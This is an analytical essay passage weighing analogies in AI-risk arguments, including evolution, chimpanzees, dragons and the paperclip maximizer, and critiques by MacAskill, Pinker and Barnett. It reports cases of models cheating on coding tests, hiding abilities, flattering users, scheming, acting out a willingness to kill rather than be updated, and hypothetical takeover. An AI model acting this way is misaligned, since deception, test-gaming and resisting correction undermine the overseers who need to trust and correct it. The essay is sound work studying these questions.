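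Cotra gave the same warning when she said that the animal may be charming but is alien, and that raising it well may not help. She did not present this as an answer to the comparison with children, which had come up earlier in the interview. There she described people who think of training as raising a child. The child sometimes gets away with eating candy, but its parents usually catch it, so it learns that going behind people's backs is a bad idea, and it may still be honest when it is strong enough to deceive them. Cotra contrasted this with the view that even one mistake in 10,000 could teach a model to cheat. She called the matter very unclear and, without mentioning the animals, suggested experiments that vary how often a human overseer makes mistakes while the model is weaker than the overseer, then check how the model behaves once it is stronger.

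The sharpest exchange was about choosing analogies selectively. Leong asked whether anyone had ever embraced all analogies, rather than just the useful and relevant ones. Nobody has, and leaving out comparisons one thinks are bad isn't dishonest. But an analogy has to be relevant to a particular claim, and Leong conceded that Cotra hadn't really explained why she found the chimpanzee useful. Leong proposed pairing each analogy with a plausible alternative and explaining why the first is better, or where AI lies between the two. Another commenter, RobertM, denied that the choice was selective. He thought that analogies pack a lot of information into a few words, which helps people quickly find out where they disagree. That is a good reason to use the chimpanzee in a conversation, but it isn't evidence that AI will be dangerous.

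Davidmanheim replied that the AI systems don't exist yet, so Barnett's own "straightforward extrapolation" of present trends is also reasoning by analogy, though the comparison is less visible. (Barnett had labelled his picture of the future as evocative, not as an argument.) Skluug, whose line that AI risk is like *Terminator* is among the post's ten examples, replied that it wasn't an analogy in the same sense as the others, because the film is literally about an AI going rogue. Someone compiling a list of quotations can easily misjudge what each speaker was doing.

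### Whether the role shifted

Barnett says what would follow if Cotra had one goal or another, but leaves open which she had. He does not accuse her of shifting the analogy's role, which would require her to have used the chimpanzee as evidence and then retreated from that use when challenged.

The first half of this pattern is partly present. When Cotra said that AI development is much more like breeding or raising than like making Google Maps, she was ranking the comparisons by how well they fit, and a listener could reasonably conclude that the chimpanzee is a guide to what AI will do. The second half is missing, because Wiblin never challenged the chimpanzee comparison. Cotra wasn't withdrawing it when she called analogies "leaky" some minutes later. She was answering a question about whether people should talk more at this level, she was describing analogies in general, and she had said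 much the same more than an hour before. In the same answer she repeated that Google Maps was the worse comparison. The chimpanzee soon reappeared, for the narrower purpose of separating strange motives from strange concepts. Nobody in the 80,000 Hours transcript stated what role the comparison had, and the transcript doesn't show that role shifting.

Cotra's main argument for worry doesn't depend on the animal analogies. It starts with human overseers missing things. Suppose a model cheats on the tests that check its code and also falsifies some financial logs. The overseers later notice the cheating and penalise it, but the falsified logs have still earned a reward. The model may learn to avoid deception in general, or it may learn which kinds people catch. Cotra expected a messy combination. The friendliness of dogs is no reason to dismiss this argument. Barnett doesn't dismiss it on those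 grounds, and he says explicitly that he isn't claiming AI systems will be aligned by default.

Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has since used a similar comparison and come closer to explaining its purpose. In a 2025 interview with CBS News, he said the best way to understand the danger "emotionally" is to imagine owning a very cute tiger cub. He separately put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% to 20%, which he called a "wild guess", according to Fortune's *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. The word "emotionally" suggests that the cub is an illustration, but Hinton added that you should worry unless you can be very sure it won't want to kill you when it grows up. This puts the burden of proof on whoever says the cub is safe, even if most cubs never turn on their owners. The same principle would apply to puppies if people didn't already have good reason to trust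 them. The comparison doesn't show whether people could have equally good reason to trust an AI system.

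## Human evolution as a model of AI training

Cotra's comparison left open what in an AI system would correspond to a chimpanzee's ancestry. Other writers worried about AI start from human ancestry, treating the natural selection that produced human minds as the closest precedent for what gradient descent does to a neural network. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use this comparison in the fourth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with anything like present methods, it will kill everyone.

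Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves in later generations, including copies carried by relatives. Biologists call this inclusive genetic fitness. Yet it produced humans who enjoy sucralose, a sweetener with almost no calories, and use birth control. An observer of our distant ancestors would have had trouble predicting either. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to be similar, writing that training would shape its eventual desires in complicated ways, "unpredictable to engineers in advance, and possibly not predictable in principle".

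*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains the mechanism with squirrels. A slight urge to bury nuts helped squirrels survive more winters, so the urge spread. They didn't need to understand winter, food and mating, as they would have if they had stored nuts as part of a plan to breed in spring. Similarly, it was easier for genes to connect a sweet taste to pleasure than to give our ancestors a concept of nutrition. Sweetness was a good proxy for nutrition until people learned to make sweet things that don't nourish them. Gradient descent also keeps whatever machinery improves a model's score soonest. The authors suspect that some chatbots flatter their users because training rewarded answers that people liked, and the models picked up something like an urge to please.

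The authors use the squirrels as evidence about AI training as well as to illustrate it. They propose to look at living creatures for lessons, and they conclude that the human role in developing AI is "that of natural selection". Another page of the If Anyone Builds It supplement, *Human Values Are Contingent*, also uses evolution as evidence. It traces human kindness to accidents of primate history and goes on to say that "many different lines of evidence" suggest alignment is hard. But the authors don't rest their whole case on biology. They call squirrel-like urges just one example of how things could go wrong, and they expect complications even from training methods with no parallel in nature.

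Soares had given the comparison a larger role in 2022, in an essay on the "sharp left turn", his term for the point when an AI's abilities suddenly carry over to many new tasks but its good behaviour does not. He wrote that "the central analogy" was that optimizing apes for genetic fitness did not produce humans who try to maximize it. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a later discussion on LessWrong, states the inference in full: in the one known case of a process creating general intelligence, the minds it created did not adopt the process's target, so alignment doesn't happen by default.

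This wording gives the evolution analogy an advantage over the chimpanzee analogy. A writer who wants a frightening animal has many to choose from, but if only one process has ever produced general intelligence, no one can have cherry-picked it. A commenter on Soares's essay questioned whether evolution is the only case, asking if raising a child also counts as developing an intelligence. If it does, there are billions of cases, and many of the children turned out roughly as their parents hoped.

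### MacAskill's review

The philosopher William MacAskill reviewed the book on X in 2025. He called evolution a fine analogy for giving a layperson the gist of AI training (an illustrative reading). He also accepted it as a way to show that a system in unfamiliar conditions doesn't automatically do what its developers trained it to do (a possibility reading). He rejected it as a guide to how difficult alignment is (an evidential reading), and said that AI training differs from evolution in ways that consistently weaken the case for pessimism.

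His basic objection is that evolution wasn't trying to produce creatures that would go on maximizing their fitness in new environments, while AI developers will be trying to do the equivalent. He added that developers, unlike evolution, can

- watch a system's behaviour in a wide range of environments, including ones they choose in order to make it fail;
- shape individual minds in detail throughout training, where evolution could only pick among randomly varied genomes;
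- use interpretability tools to look inside a network and partly understand what it is doing;
- train away any general desire to replicate or gain power, which evolution rewarded intensely.

The replies mixed two disagreements. One is over the evidential question of whether these differences make AI easier to align than evolution's record suggests. The other is over whether Yudkowsky and Soares had used the analogy in the way MacAskill rejected.

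### Tools that evolution lacked

Defenders of the book mostly concede that the differences are real. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agreed that engineers have many tools that evolution didn't. But he thought these tools very unlikely to be enough if companies race to build superintelligence, because developers patch the symptoms of bad behaviour without understanding the causes. For example, researchers might work hard to make a model behave well, only for it to misbehave when a user switches to Portuguese. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident that all the available work, including work done with the help of AI systems, would be insufficient.

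Evolution did not involve testing creatures in staged situations or inspecting their brains, so its failure to produce people who pursue genetic fitness is no evidence about how well those methods work. The commenter who had asked Soares about children similarly argued that any successful approach to alignment will exploit some difference between AI development and evolution, and that the human case therefore doesn't help distinguish approaches that exploit a useful difference from those that don't.

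A LessWrong commenter replied to the point about testing by arguing that humans, besides moving between environments, went from barely being able to alter the world to being able to remake it, which gave them far better ways to satisfy their old desires. The commenter thought an AI that became able to act without human consent would go through the same kind of change, and that developers couldn't rehearse it convincingly. Similarly, nobody can test how a person would behave as emperor of the galaxy, because the person wouldn't believe the test. If this is right, MacAskill's point about varied environments is much less reassuring. But the argument depends on whether a capable AI could recognize a test, which researchers can investigate without reference to human evolution.

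Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has proposed animal breeding as a better comparison than natural selection, because people can deliberately shape AI training. He thought that humans bred to be friendly and accept correction would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of these friendly humans kept running the programme carefully, he thought it might not break down until abilities were far beyond those of current humans. The LessWrong commenter replied that breeding leaves out the sudden growth in what the creature can do. That is true of dog breeding, but Christiano's version includes breeders who get smarter along with the animals, though AI companies may not resemble such breeders.

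A few critics dispute the analogy's account of evolution. One pointed out that humans are far more successful than other apes by any measure of genetic fitness, which would be strange if evolution had failed to align us with genetic fitness. Another noted that biologists usually define a genotype's fitness relative to others in the same species, and that fitness changes with the surroundings, so it isn't clear that evolution has a fixed target. The first objection shows that badly matched motives can still produce the "intended" result for a long time. Someone worried about AI could accept that and still ask what happens as birth control spreads.

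### Bentham's Bulldog and Harms

Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger, agreed with much of MacAskill's view and put the chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone at 2.6%. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied at length. Several of their exchanges are about how evolution compares with reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a system for some outputs and penalizes others.

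Bentham's Bulldog thought AI systems lack anything like the human enjoyment of sex, which once reliably led to children. Harms suggested a dozen candidates, including politeness, refusing to reproduce copyrighted material, getting people to press the like button, and ending every answer with a question. All of them accompany good behaviour in training but would be bad as ultimate goals. The answer is useful because it identifies features of AI systems that researchers can examine, although a habit of asking questions isn't yet a motive that would survive in a much more capable system.

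The difference that Bentham's Bulldog called "most critical" was that evolution selected creatures for being fit and never for caring about fitness. Harms replied that reinforcement learning has the same limitation, since the reward depends on what the system does, not on what it believes. In conversation, Bentham's Bulldog said he meant that intelligent people are involved in the process and check whether they are getting what they want. Harms agreed that this is important but doubted that the checkers would anticipate enough. He imagined a person whose mind has been copied into a computer and who then edits it to want only accounting work. Almost none of a language model's training concerns how to treat such a being, just as nothing in our ancestors' lives prepared them for condoms.

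Bentham's Bulldog also described existing models as nice and friendly, and Harms disagreed. Harms named Microsoft's Sydney, OpenAI's 4o and xAI's Grok as models that had behaved antisocially, and attributed 4o's flattery directly to training on human approval. The behavior of current models is evidence about AI itself, so it is worth more than another comparison with squirrels.

Bentham's Bulldog put AI risk at 2.6% by multiplying five probabilities: 90% that people build superintelligent agents, 30% that ordinary training fails to align them, 30% that better methods fail too, 40% that nobody shuts the project down after a near miss, and 80% that the AI is then able to take over. If the evolution analogy convinced him that ordinary training always fails, the second probability would become 100%, but the total would rise only to 8.6%, and he would still be mostly optimistic. Harms argued that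 the steps cannot be separated in this way, because the better methods on the blogger's list include more reinforcement learning, which the previous step already assumes has failed. If those methods always failed as well, the total would be 29%.

### Genomes and lifetimes

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, compared AI training with what happens to one generation of animals. The animals go through many billions of steps of learning over their lives, but everything they learn is lost when they die. Selection slightly changes the balance of traits, and the next generation starts again. Pope concluded that human abilities advanced rapidly for reasons peculiar to evolution, and that evolution is therefore a bad analogy for how AI systems gain abilities in training.

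His argument was about abilities, but it also applies to motives. A modern person who likes sucralose and a prehistoric forager are products of separate training runs, and the modern person's run took place in a world that already had sweeteners. So the difference in their behaviour doesn't show how a single trained mind would behave once its circumstances changed, which is what people worried about AI want to know.

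A related objection is that selection acts on genomes, whereas gradient descent adjusts the whole network. The LessWrong commenter 1a3orn argued that evolution produces the settings with which minds learn, rather than the minds themselves. People come to like ice cream because they eat it and their brains register a reward. On this view, the liking is unsurprising, and 1a3orn thought this made misalignment look much less likely.

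Another commenter tried to rebuild the argument to survive this objection. In this version, an intelligent designer called Ev makes humans on the savannah 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful ability to learn within their lifetimes, which she steers with pain to discourage injury and a taste for sugar to encourage eating. She tests and adjusts her design, then leaves them alone. Today they walk around ladders out of superstition, explore imaginary worlds in video games, and take drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them. Ev corresponds to the programmers, a human lifetime to training, and an adult to the finished AI.

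This version is better because it compares learning with learning and because Ev has the foresight that MacAskill said evolution lacked. But Ev never existed, so although the real humans in the story show that a learning system can outgrow the rewards that shaped it, readers must judge for themselves how often a careful designer would fail. The designer also walks away for 100,000 years, which assumes that people will eventually let AI systems act without supervision, as the commenter says he expects.

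In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares themselves note that natural selection had to fit everything it learned about building a human into three billion DNA bases, or about 750 megabytes. Gradient descent calculates, for every batch of text, how a small change to each of billions of parameters would have affected the model's predictions. Critics find this reassuring because it means finer control. Yudkowsky and Soares argue, more gloomily, that because genes had little room, the simplest way to make a human who seemed like a good friend was to make one who really was. A large network, in their view, has room for a huge number of conversational patterns and can learn to seem friendly in all of them without being so.

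Both inferences could be right, since a process that can shape a mind in more detail can also store more exceptions to a rule. But the authors' use of the difference limits what the analogy can show. They say that if evolution ran again from roughly the jellyfish stage, it would almost certainly not produce the same values. If so, human values are one of many possible results and tell us little about which goals an AI would have, although they still support the claim that such goals are hard to predict.

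Evolution and AI training may also differ in which solutions they reach easily. 1a3orn pointed out that a mutation can set off a very long chain of events in a growing body with no extra burden on the genome, whereas deep learning favours solutions that a network can compute in a few steps. By the supplement's estimate, Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model from 2024, runs about 500 sequential steps for each token (a short piece of text) it produces. If each process keeps whatever it reaches most easily, as the squirrel argument says, the two may settle on very different shortcuts.

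### Whether the analogy predicts anything else

1a3orn also asked whether comparing AI to evolution has "predictive power apart from doom". As far as 1a3orn could see, the comparison doesn't explain why Adam and AdamW, two common variants of gradient descent, behave differently, or what kinds of solutions neural networks tend to learn. If it doesn't help predict anything that people can already check, there isn't much reason to trust it about superintelligence.

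One reply listed facts so basic that people forget the analogy predicts them. A network can fit its training data too closely and do badly on anything else, just as a species can adapt to one niche and struggle outside it. A network that learns one task and then another often loses the first skill, much as species often lose structures they no longer need. Training a model to resist attacks tends to make it worse overall, and antibiotic-resistant bacteria likewise lose out to ordinary ones when no antibiotic is around.

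1a3orn was unconvinced because the commenter had matched these facts to evolution after researchers already knew them. The brain has a better record, having inspired convolutional networks, which process images, and experience replay, in which a system learns again from stored experiences. 1a3orn knew of no comparable success for evolution. They also disagreed about the size of the adjustments made in training, which engineers usually reduce as training goes on. 1a3orn knew of nothing like this in evolution. The other commenter replied that complex organisms generally have lower mutation rates per unit of DNA, so somebody clever could have predicted the smaller adjustments. That may be true, but nobody is on record as having predicted them.

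The list shows that the two processes share general features, which is useful to a person who knows nothing about neural networks but much less so to somebody who does. 1a3orn thought that even a modest knowledge of deep learning makes the analogy redundant. This is close to Norton's view of Galileo's mountains, that you can drop the comparison once you have the fact that covers both cases. Some people have looked for such a fact in mathematics. Under simplifying assumptions, repeatedly mutating and selecting amounts to taking small, approximate steps of gradient descent. A sceptic answered that the only meaningful connection is that both processes search locally and involve randomness. Even if the equivalence holds, it describes only how the two processes search, so showing what the resulting minds will want requires further argument.

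According to the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, AI systems today are learning to do whatever earns a thumbs-up from users over what is good for those users, as theory had predicted for decades. This is a successful prediction about what AI systems would want, and it supports those who worry about AI risk. But the same page gives a simpler reason for it, which is that the training data fit both goals equally well. Someone could have made the prediction from that alone, without an analogy to evolution.

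### Which role Yudkowsky and Soares intended

Jeremy Gillen accepted that MacAskill's disanalogies were true. He objected to MacAskill's summary of the book, in which evolution produced unpredictable and misaligned desires, and superintelligence will therefore do so too. Gillen thought this removed the premises that make the argument work and pretended that the analogy alone supported the strong conclusion. His own reconstruction, which he reordered for clarity, goes as follows:

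1. Evolution and a series of examples from AI show that the relationship between a training environment and the resulting preferences is complicated, even in a single training run, and that people don't understand it well. The book calls the odd effects "complications". So alignment is not trivial, and fools shouldn't attempt it.
2. Some complications are hard to spot and some are hard to patch. Gillen thinks this would be enough for an intermediate level of difficulty, though the book doesn't explicitly draw that conclusion.
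3. Some complications may appear only after an AI has done a great deal of thinking and learning, some only after it has reflected on itself and corrected itself, and some only after AIs have built new AIs. So removing all of them is unrealistically difficult, and nobody should try it with anything like current understanding.

In this version, evolution supports only the modest opening claim. MacAskill's disanalogies are mainly about the whole process of building an AI, in which people check the results and make changes, so Gillen thought they missed the claim about a single run. He allowed that they could count against the premises about spotting and patching complications, since tests and interpretability might help developers spot them and detailed shaping might help patch them. But he thought the odd behaviour of existing language models showed that current techniques do neither well,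 and that MacAskill had ignored the complications that appear late.

Gillen is describing a misdirected refutation, though he doesn't use the term. The charge is only partly fair. MacAskill had accepted that the analogy shows a trained system can go wrong in new conditions, which is close to Gillen's first step, and he had said exactly which use of the analogy he was rejecting. The reconstruction also has a gap, which Gillen pointed out. The chapter gives only brief support for the claim about spotting complications and none for the claim about patching them. A reader who finds those premises unsupported could reasonably feel that the argument relies mostly on the analogy with evolution.

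A commenter asked which of MacAskill's points could not apply to a single training process. Gillen explained that by this he meant gradient descent running on a training set, with no human adjusting it. The commenter answered that "a very small proportion of readers" would confidently interpret the book that way. If the argument is so narrow, the commenter said, the book needed to explain how it applies to training in practice, and the commenter didn't remember it doing so. The commenter thought this was fine for a popular book but unfair as a standard for its critics. Gillen replied that most readers would see that the evolution analogy needs the other premises if they were pointed to a passage near the end of the chapter. The passage says that if all the complications were visible early and had easy solutions, the book would claim only that everyone dies if any *fool* builds it.

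So each of them was guessing about readers, and neither had asked any. The passage shows that the authors meant the argument to have more than one premise, but not how much of its persuasiveness came from the analogy. Another comment in the thread defended compressed summaries. Both sides offer rough arguments rather than proofs, so a critic who thinks the supporting arguments fail may fairly say that the case rests mostly on what is left.

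A similar dispute began when Bentham's Bulldog complained that the book "largely relied on" evolution where it should have given detailed arguments. He thought the comparison was fine as an intuition pump (a story that brings out an intuition) but not decisive. Harms replied that the book gives simple arguments and then spends many words on the intuition because that helps uninformed readers most. As an example, Harms cited a passage that Bentham's Bulldog had quoted from the supplement, about an AI that learns to paint a barn red. The AI might come to care about smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, since any of these would get the barn painted. The passage never mentions evolution, yet Bentham's Bulldog answered it with five differences between evolution and reinforcement learning, most of which don't affect the barn argument.

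Harms then went through all five anyway and concluded that the analogy is closer than the blogger thinks. Its closeness would hardly matter if the analogy were only meant to help readers understand, so Harms was also defending it as evidence. He could do both without contradiction.

They also disagreed about what the book set out to prove. Harms said its thesis is that everyone will die, and that it doesn't argue that readers should be more than 90% sure of this. He thought it would be a mistake for a non-expert to become as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares after reading one short book. A commenter who had reviewed the book agreed that this would be a mistake, but said readers of a book with that title can expect it to explain why extinction is almost certain. The commenter thought Yudkowsky and Soares largely didn't attempt this, and that a disclaimer in the introduction would have prevented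 the complaint. Bentham's Bulldog, by contrast, seemed to treat the evolution analogy as a failed attempt to do so. Other reviewers noticed gaps without blaming the evolution analogy in particular. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found examples that "don't quite make sense" and premises that the book doesn't fully explain. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* recommends the book to lay readers as the best available explanation of the basic case, although the reviewer was not persuaded of its thesis.

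Bensinger's reply to MacAskill comes closest to a shift from evidence to illustration. He wrote that evolution "illustrates" the point that the link between a training target and a mind's final goals is complex by default, and he restated the case in three steps without mentioning evolution. This can look like a retreat from Soares's "central analogy" and the supplement's use of natural selection. But Bensinger was speaking for himself, and he said that the analogy isn't *just* an argument from evolution's failure to ours, so it could still partly be one. Yudkowsky and Soares had written about the differences between evolution and AI training before the reviews appeared, and in the same pages of If Anyone Builds It they advised care with biological analogies in general. None of these texts shows them using evolution as evidence and then denying it when challenged.

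Ronny Fernandez wrote on Twitter that he disliked the evolution analogy except as an illustration. He doubted that it was what had convinced the people who use it, and said it hadn't convinced him. If he is right about them, a critic who refutes the analogy shouldn't expect to change their minds, and the people who use it could save time by starting with whatever did convince them.

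## Dragons, paperclips and critics who refute the story

Human evolution really happened, so people can argue about what it shows, but some of the best-known examples in the AI debate are fictional. Critics sometimes treat a flaw in the story as a flaw in the argument behind it. The most famous example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make paperclips.

### What Bostrom used the paperclips for

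In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) described a paperclip-making superintelligence twice. He first used it to argue that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. One superintelligence might want only to serve humanity and have no desire to rebel, while another might want only to make as many paperclips as possible and resist any attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper, he imagined well-meaning programmers making a big mistake in designing a machine's goals. The machine could then turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

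Both passages are about what could happen. Bostrom gave no probability for paperclips or any other mistaken goal, and he called his paper a "cartoonish sketch". He concluded that the overall risk seemed lowest if people built superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible, which suggests he didn't think the paperclips showed that disaster was likely.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, later named the general claim the orthogonality thesis, which holds that, with some caveats, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Making paperclips is one such goal. According to *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), it is a good illustration because nobody is likely to build a machine with that goal and because paperclips stir little emotion, unlike curing cancer or winning a war.

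The paperclip maximizer is, strictly speaking, a thought experiment and not an analogy. It is already an AI, so there is no separate source to compare with AI. When the aim is to show that something is possible, it also differs from a real case such as the cane toads, which did spread. An imaginary machine shows that something is possible only if its description contains no hidden contradiction and breaks no law of nature, so a critic should check those conditions first.

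### Pinker's objection

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, objects that the machine in the paperclip story would have to be both brilliant and idiotic. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* quotes his argument that a system pursuing paperclips while oblivious to every other goal would be "artificially stupid", and that a technologically sophisticated society would never invent it and give it power. He adds that people who imagine AI systems taking over wrongly assume that intelligence brings a will to power.

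"Oblivious" could mean either ignorant or indifferent here. A machine that didn't know people object to becoming paperclips would probably be easy to defeat. But Bostrom's machine resists attempts to change its goal, so it presumably understands that people want something else and doesn't care, just as a con artist understands that the victims would like to keep their savings. Calling this indifference stupid doesn't make the machine less dangerous. Pinker himself had separated goals from intelligence in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), where he wrote that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence itself", which is very close to the orthogonality thesis. The charge of idiocy therefore applies only to a version of the story in which the machine misunderstands a request for paperclips.

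Nobody would make paperclips the only goal of a powerful machine, but that doesn't undermine an example chosen partly for being unlikely. Pinker's remark about a sophisticated society is a stronger objection if it means, more broadly, that developers would discover any seriously wrong goal before giving a system power. That would make what Bostrom describes in his second passage improbable, though it wouldn't affect the first. Pinker would need evidence for this claim, because finding a wrong goal inside a trained system is much harder than noticing an explicit instruction to make paperclips. Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* states the worry that AI may become extremely good at achieving something other than what people really want, and does so without using an absurd request as the example.

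The point about a will to power applies to neither the story nor the general claim. The paperclip maximizer wants paperclips, and would want power only because it would help make them. Theorists call paperclips its final goal and power an instrumental one. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom (2019) recalls explaining this distinction at an event, minutes before Pinker raised an objection that it had already answered. Another sceptic, Michael Shermer, argued in Scientific American that a computer that wants to turn the world into paperclips must have emotions. His argument would cover any goal, so it applies to the general claim too, but it isn't convincing, because a chess program steers towards checkmate without feeling anything.

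In *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now*, Pinker (2019) named climate change and nuclear war as threats he worries about and contrasted them with "AI turning us into paper clips". This uses the illustration as a name for the whole worry, which makes the worry easy to dismiss. *Critique of Existential Threats chapter in Enlightenment Now* quotes the writer Phil Torres, who accused Pinker's book of attacking straw men, including on misaligned superintelligence. The accusation seems fair about Pinker's idiotic machine, but less so about his claim that developers would notice.

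### Mink, Sable and the dragons

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a broader complaint, that Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is hard to reply to because it is "more of an extended metaphor than an argument". The three critics founded Mechanize, an AI company, and Barnett is the one who asked why Cotra hadn't chosen a golden retriever. They point out that nearly every chapter of the book opens with an allegory or is a story. The chapter with the main argument for misalignment includes a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens watching Earth, and more than 1,400 words about Galvanic, an imaginary company that trains an AI called Mink. One of the book's three parts is a story about an AI called Sable.

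A word count shows which methods of persuasion a book uses, but not whether its argument works. S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a line-by-line reply, called Yudkowsky's love of metaphors an "unfortunate quirk" and restated the argument without them. In that version, people can't yet tell from an AI's internals why it does one thing and not another, and its goals correlate at best with what training rewarded, not with what its developers wanted. Such goals are hard to predict and unlikely to coincide with human flourishing, so a superintelligence would come into conflict with people and win. Sable's story only illustrates how it might win. A reader can reject every step of this argument without mentioning Mink or Sable.

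The dragon analogy is a better test because the critics answer it directly. Some people hope that AI will improve slowly enough for society to adapt. According to Barnett and colleagues, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if you enslaved unfriendly dragons, it wouldn't matter much how fast they grew, because once mature they would nod to each other and roast you. *What if AI is developed only slowly*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, makes the same claim without dragons and says the book's predictions are about "endpoints, not pathways". The page argues that if AI systems keep improving and people can't keep up, power passes to the AIs until some group of them can take the planet's resources. However long that takes, what happens next depends on what those AIs want.

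Barnett and colleagues call the comparison clearly flawed because dragons don't exist, so nobody can know whether the speed at which they mature affects how safe people can make them. This objection would be decisive if the dragons were evidence. But they illustrate an if-then claim, which doesn't require real dragons any more than the security officer's worm required real lilies. If the dragons are hostile and stay hostile, growing up slowly only delays the harm they do.

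The main weakness is in the "if", because the story's dragons are unfriendly from beginning to end. People who hope for slow progress would use the extra time to try to change AI systems' goals. The story leaves out that possibility, which is the point in dispute, and it would have this fault even if dragons were real. The critics come close to saying so when they ask whether slower growth could make dragons safer.

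They then make a much stronger argument that doesn't rely on dragons. From GPT-1 to GPT-5, they write, OpenAI's language models became dramatically more controllable because the company released them, observed problems and fixed those problems in later versions. This is evidence about AI, and it bears on the general claim. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that engineers can test their methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, while the methods have to work the first time on a system that could. They also doubt that the dangerous system would reveal itself early, arguing in *Will there be warning shots?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, that an AI able to kill every human is not the sort that makes clumsy mistakes and leaves people a chance to shut it down. The central question is whether success with weaker models carries over to such a system, and neither side can settle it with an analogy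 about dragons.

### What remains without the stories

The essay's stronger charge is that little evidence remains once the stories are removed. The critics want a theory that also makes predictions about systems people can test now, not proof that a hostile superintelligence already exists. They call a theory that predicts only what superintelligence will do "functionally unfalsifiable". This criticism is aimed at the theory rather than the stories, so it would hold even if every parable were an excellent illustration.

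The nearest thing to evidence they found is a list in If Anyone Builds It's *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*. It has six entries:

1. An early version of Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, lied about its goals, hid its abilities, forged legal documents and tried to write self-spreading malware. Anthropic said the released version behaved roughly like other models.
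2. In a scenario that Anthropic invented, nine out of ten models showed, or at least acted out, a willingness to kill a person rather than undergo an update.
3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on hard programming tasks. One user reported that it apologised when caught and then cheated in places that were harder to spot.
4. xAI's Grok made antisemitic statements and called itself "MechaHitler".
5. ChatGPT began flattering its users extravagantly after an update.
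6. Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately chose unusual situations. An AI that deeply wants to help and an AI with stranger drives that normally coincide with helping would both be pleasant on an ordinary day, so pleasant behavior on such a day is almost no evidence for either. Only edge cases can distinguish the two, and Yudkowsky and Soares think AI behavior in these cases looks just like what "alien drives" would produce.

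Barnett and colleagues reject all six because the behaviour is human. Hitler was a real person and an antisemite, so they think a theory of "human drives" fits the list better. They add that such behaviour is rare. They also dismiss the strange outputs that jailbreaks (inputs designed to make a model break its rules) can produce, because they see no reason to expect a superintelligence to be in an environment that selects inputs to trip it up.

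They are right that the list is poor evidence for *alien* drives. Language models learn from human writing, so we would expect a good imitator to blackmail and flatter sometimes. But the supplement also uses the cases to show that models do things their developers never intended, and they can show this whether or not the behaviour is human. S.K. remarks that if AI systems have human drives, aligning them could be as hard as keeping Germans from endorsing Nazism. S.K. also points out that Grok's outburst needed no jailbreak. It reportedly followed an instruction from xAI not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

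The same page of the supplement describes odder behaviour that the essay leaves out. For example, a Claude model playing Minecraft repeatedly walled other players into a small box to "protect" them, and conversations between language models can drift into strange gibberish. These are better candidates for alien drives than MechaHitler, and nobody had to trick the models into behaving this way.

The critics also say that the theory would most naturally predict AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and that people rarely, if ever, catch them doing this. But the theory does predict good behaviour under ordinary conditions, and S.K. adds that no current model could survive without people, so it would gain nothing by killing them. Platformer, a technology newsletter, has since referred to revelations that OpenAI models schemed against the company for months on secret message boards. This is much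 less extreme than planning extinction, but it is the kind of specific evidence about real systems' motives or habits that the critics had asked for.

Still, the charge of unfalsifiability has some force. *Doesn’t the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that Claude's resistance to becoming harmful isn't strong evidence that it cares about harmlessness, because many imperfect substitutes for harmlessness would produce the same resistance. If bad behaviour supports the theory and good behaviour hardly counts against it, the theory may seem impossible to refute. By Bayes' rule, if a scandal supports a theory, the absence of scandals must count against it, though possibly by much less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the theory of odd drives gives a 10% chance of a scandal in any month and its rival gives 1%. A scandal multiplies the odds in favour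 of odd drives by 10, and a quiet month multiplies them by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. One quiet month barely changes the odds, but about 24 would cancel the scandal. To answer the charge, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to say how much good behaviour, and under what conditions, should change their minds.

Some people credit Yudkowsky with predicting the failures that have occurred. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues disagreed, citing a 1998 paper in which researchers trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle towards a target. They rewarded it for approaching but didn't penalise it for moving away, so it rode in circles. If such failures were already familiar, predicting more of them deserves little credit. The failures are still evidence that a system can get its reward without doing what its designers wanted.

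### Cookies, Microsoft and a child who condemns lending

The essay also makes comparisons, which should be examined the same way. The first responds to a passage in the supplement, which says that many possible goals could make an AI enjoy acting nice, and that most of them would turn out badly if a very capable AI pursued them hard. Barnett and colleagues imagine a co-worker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Many goals could explain the cookies too, including a plan to poison everyone, but that plan is implausible without specific evidence.

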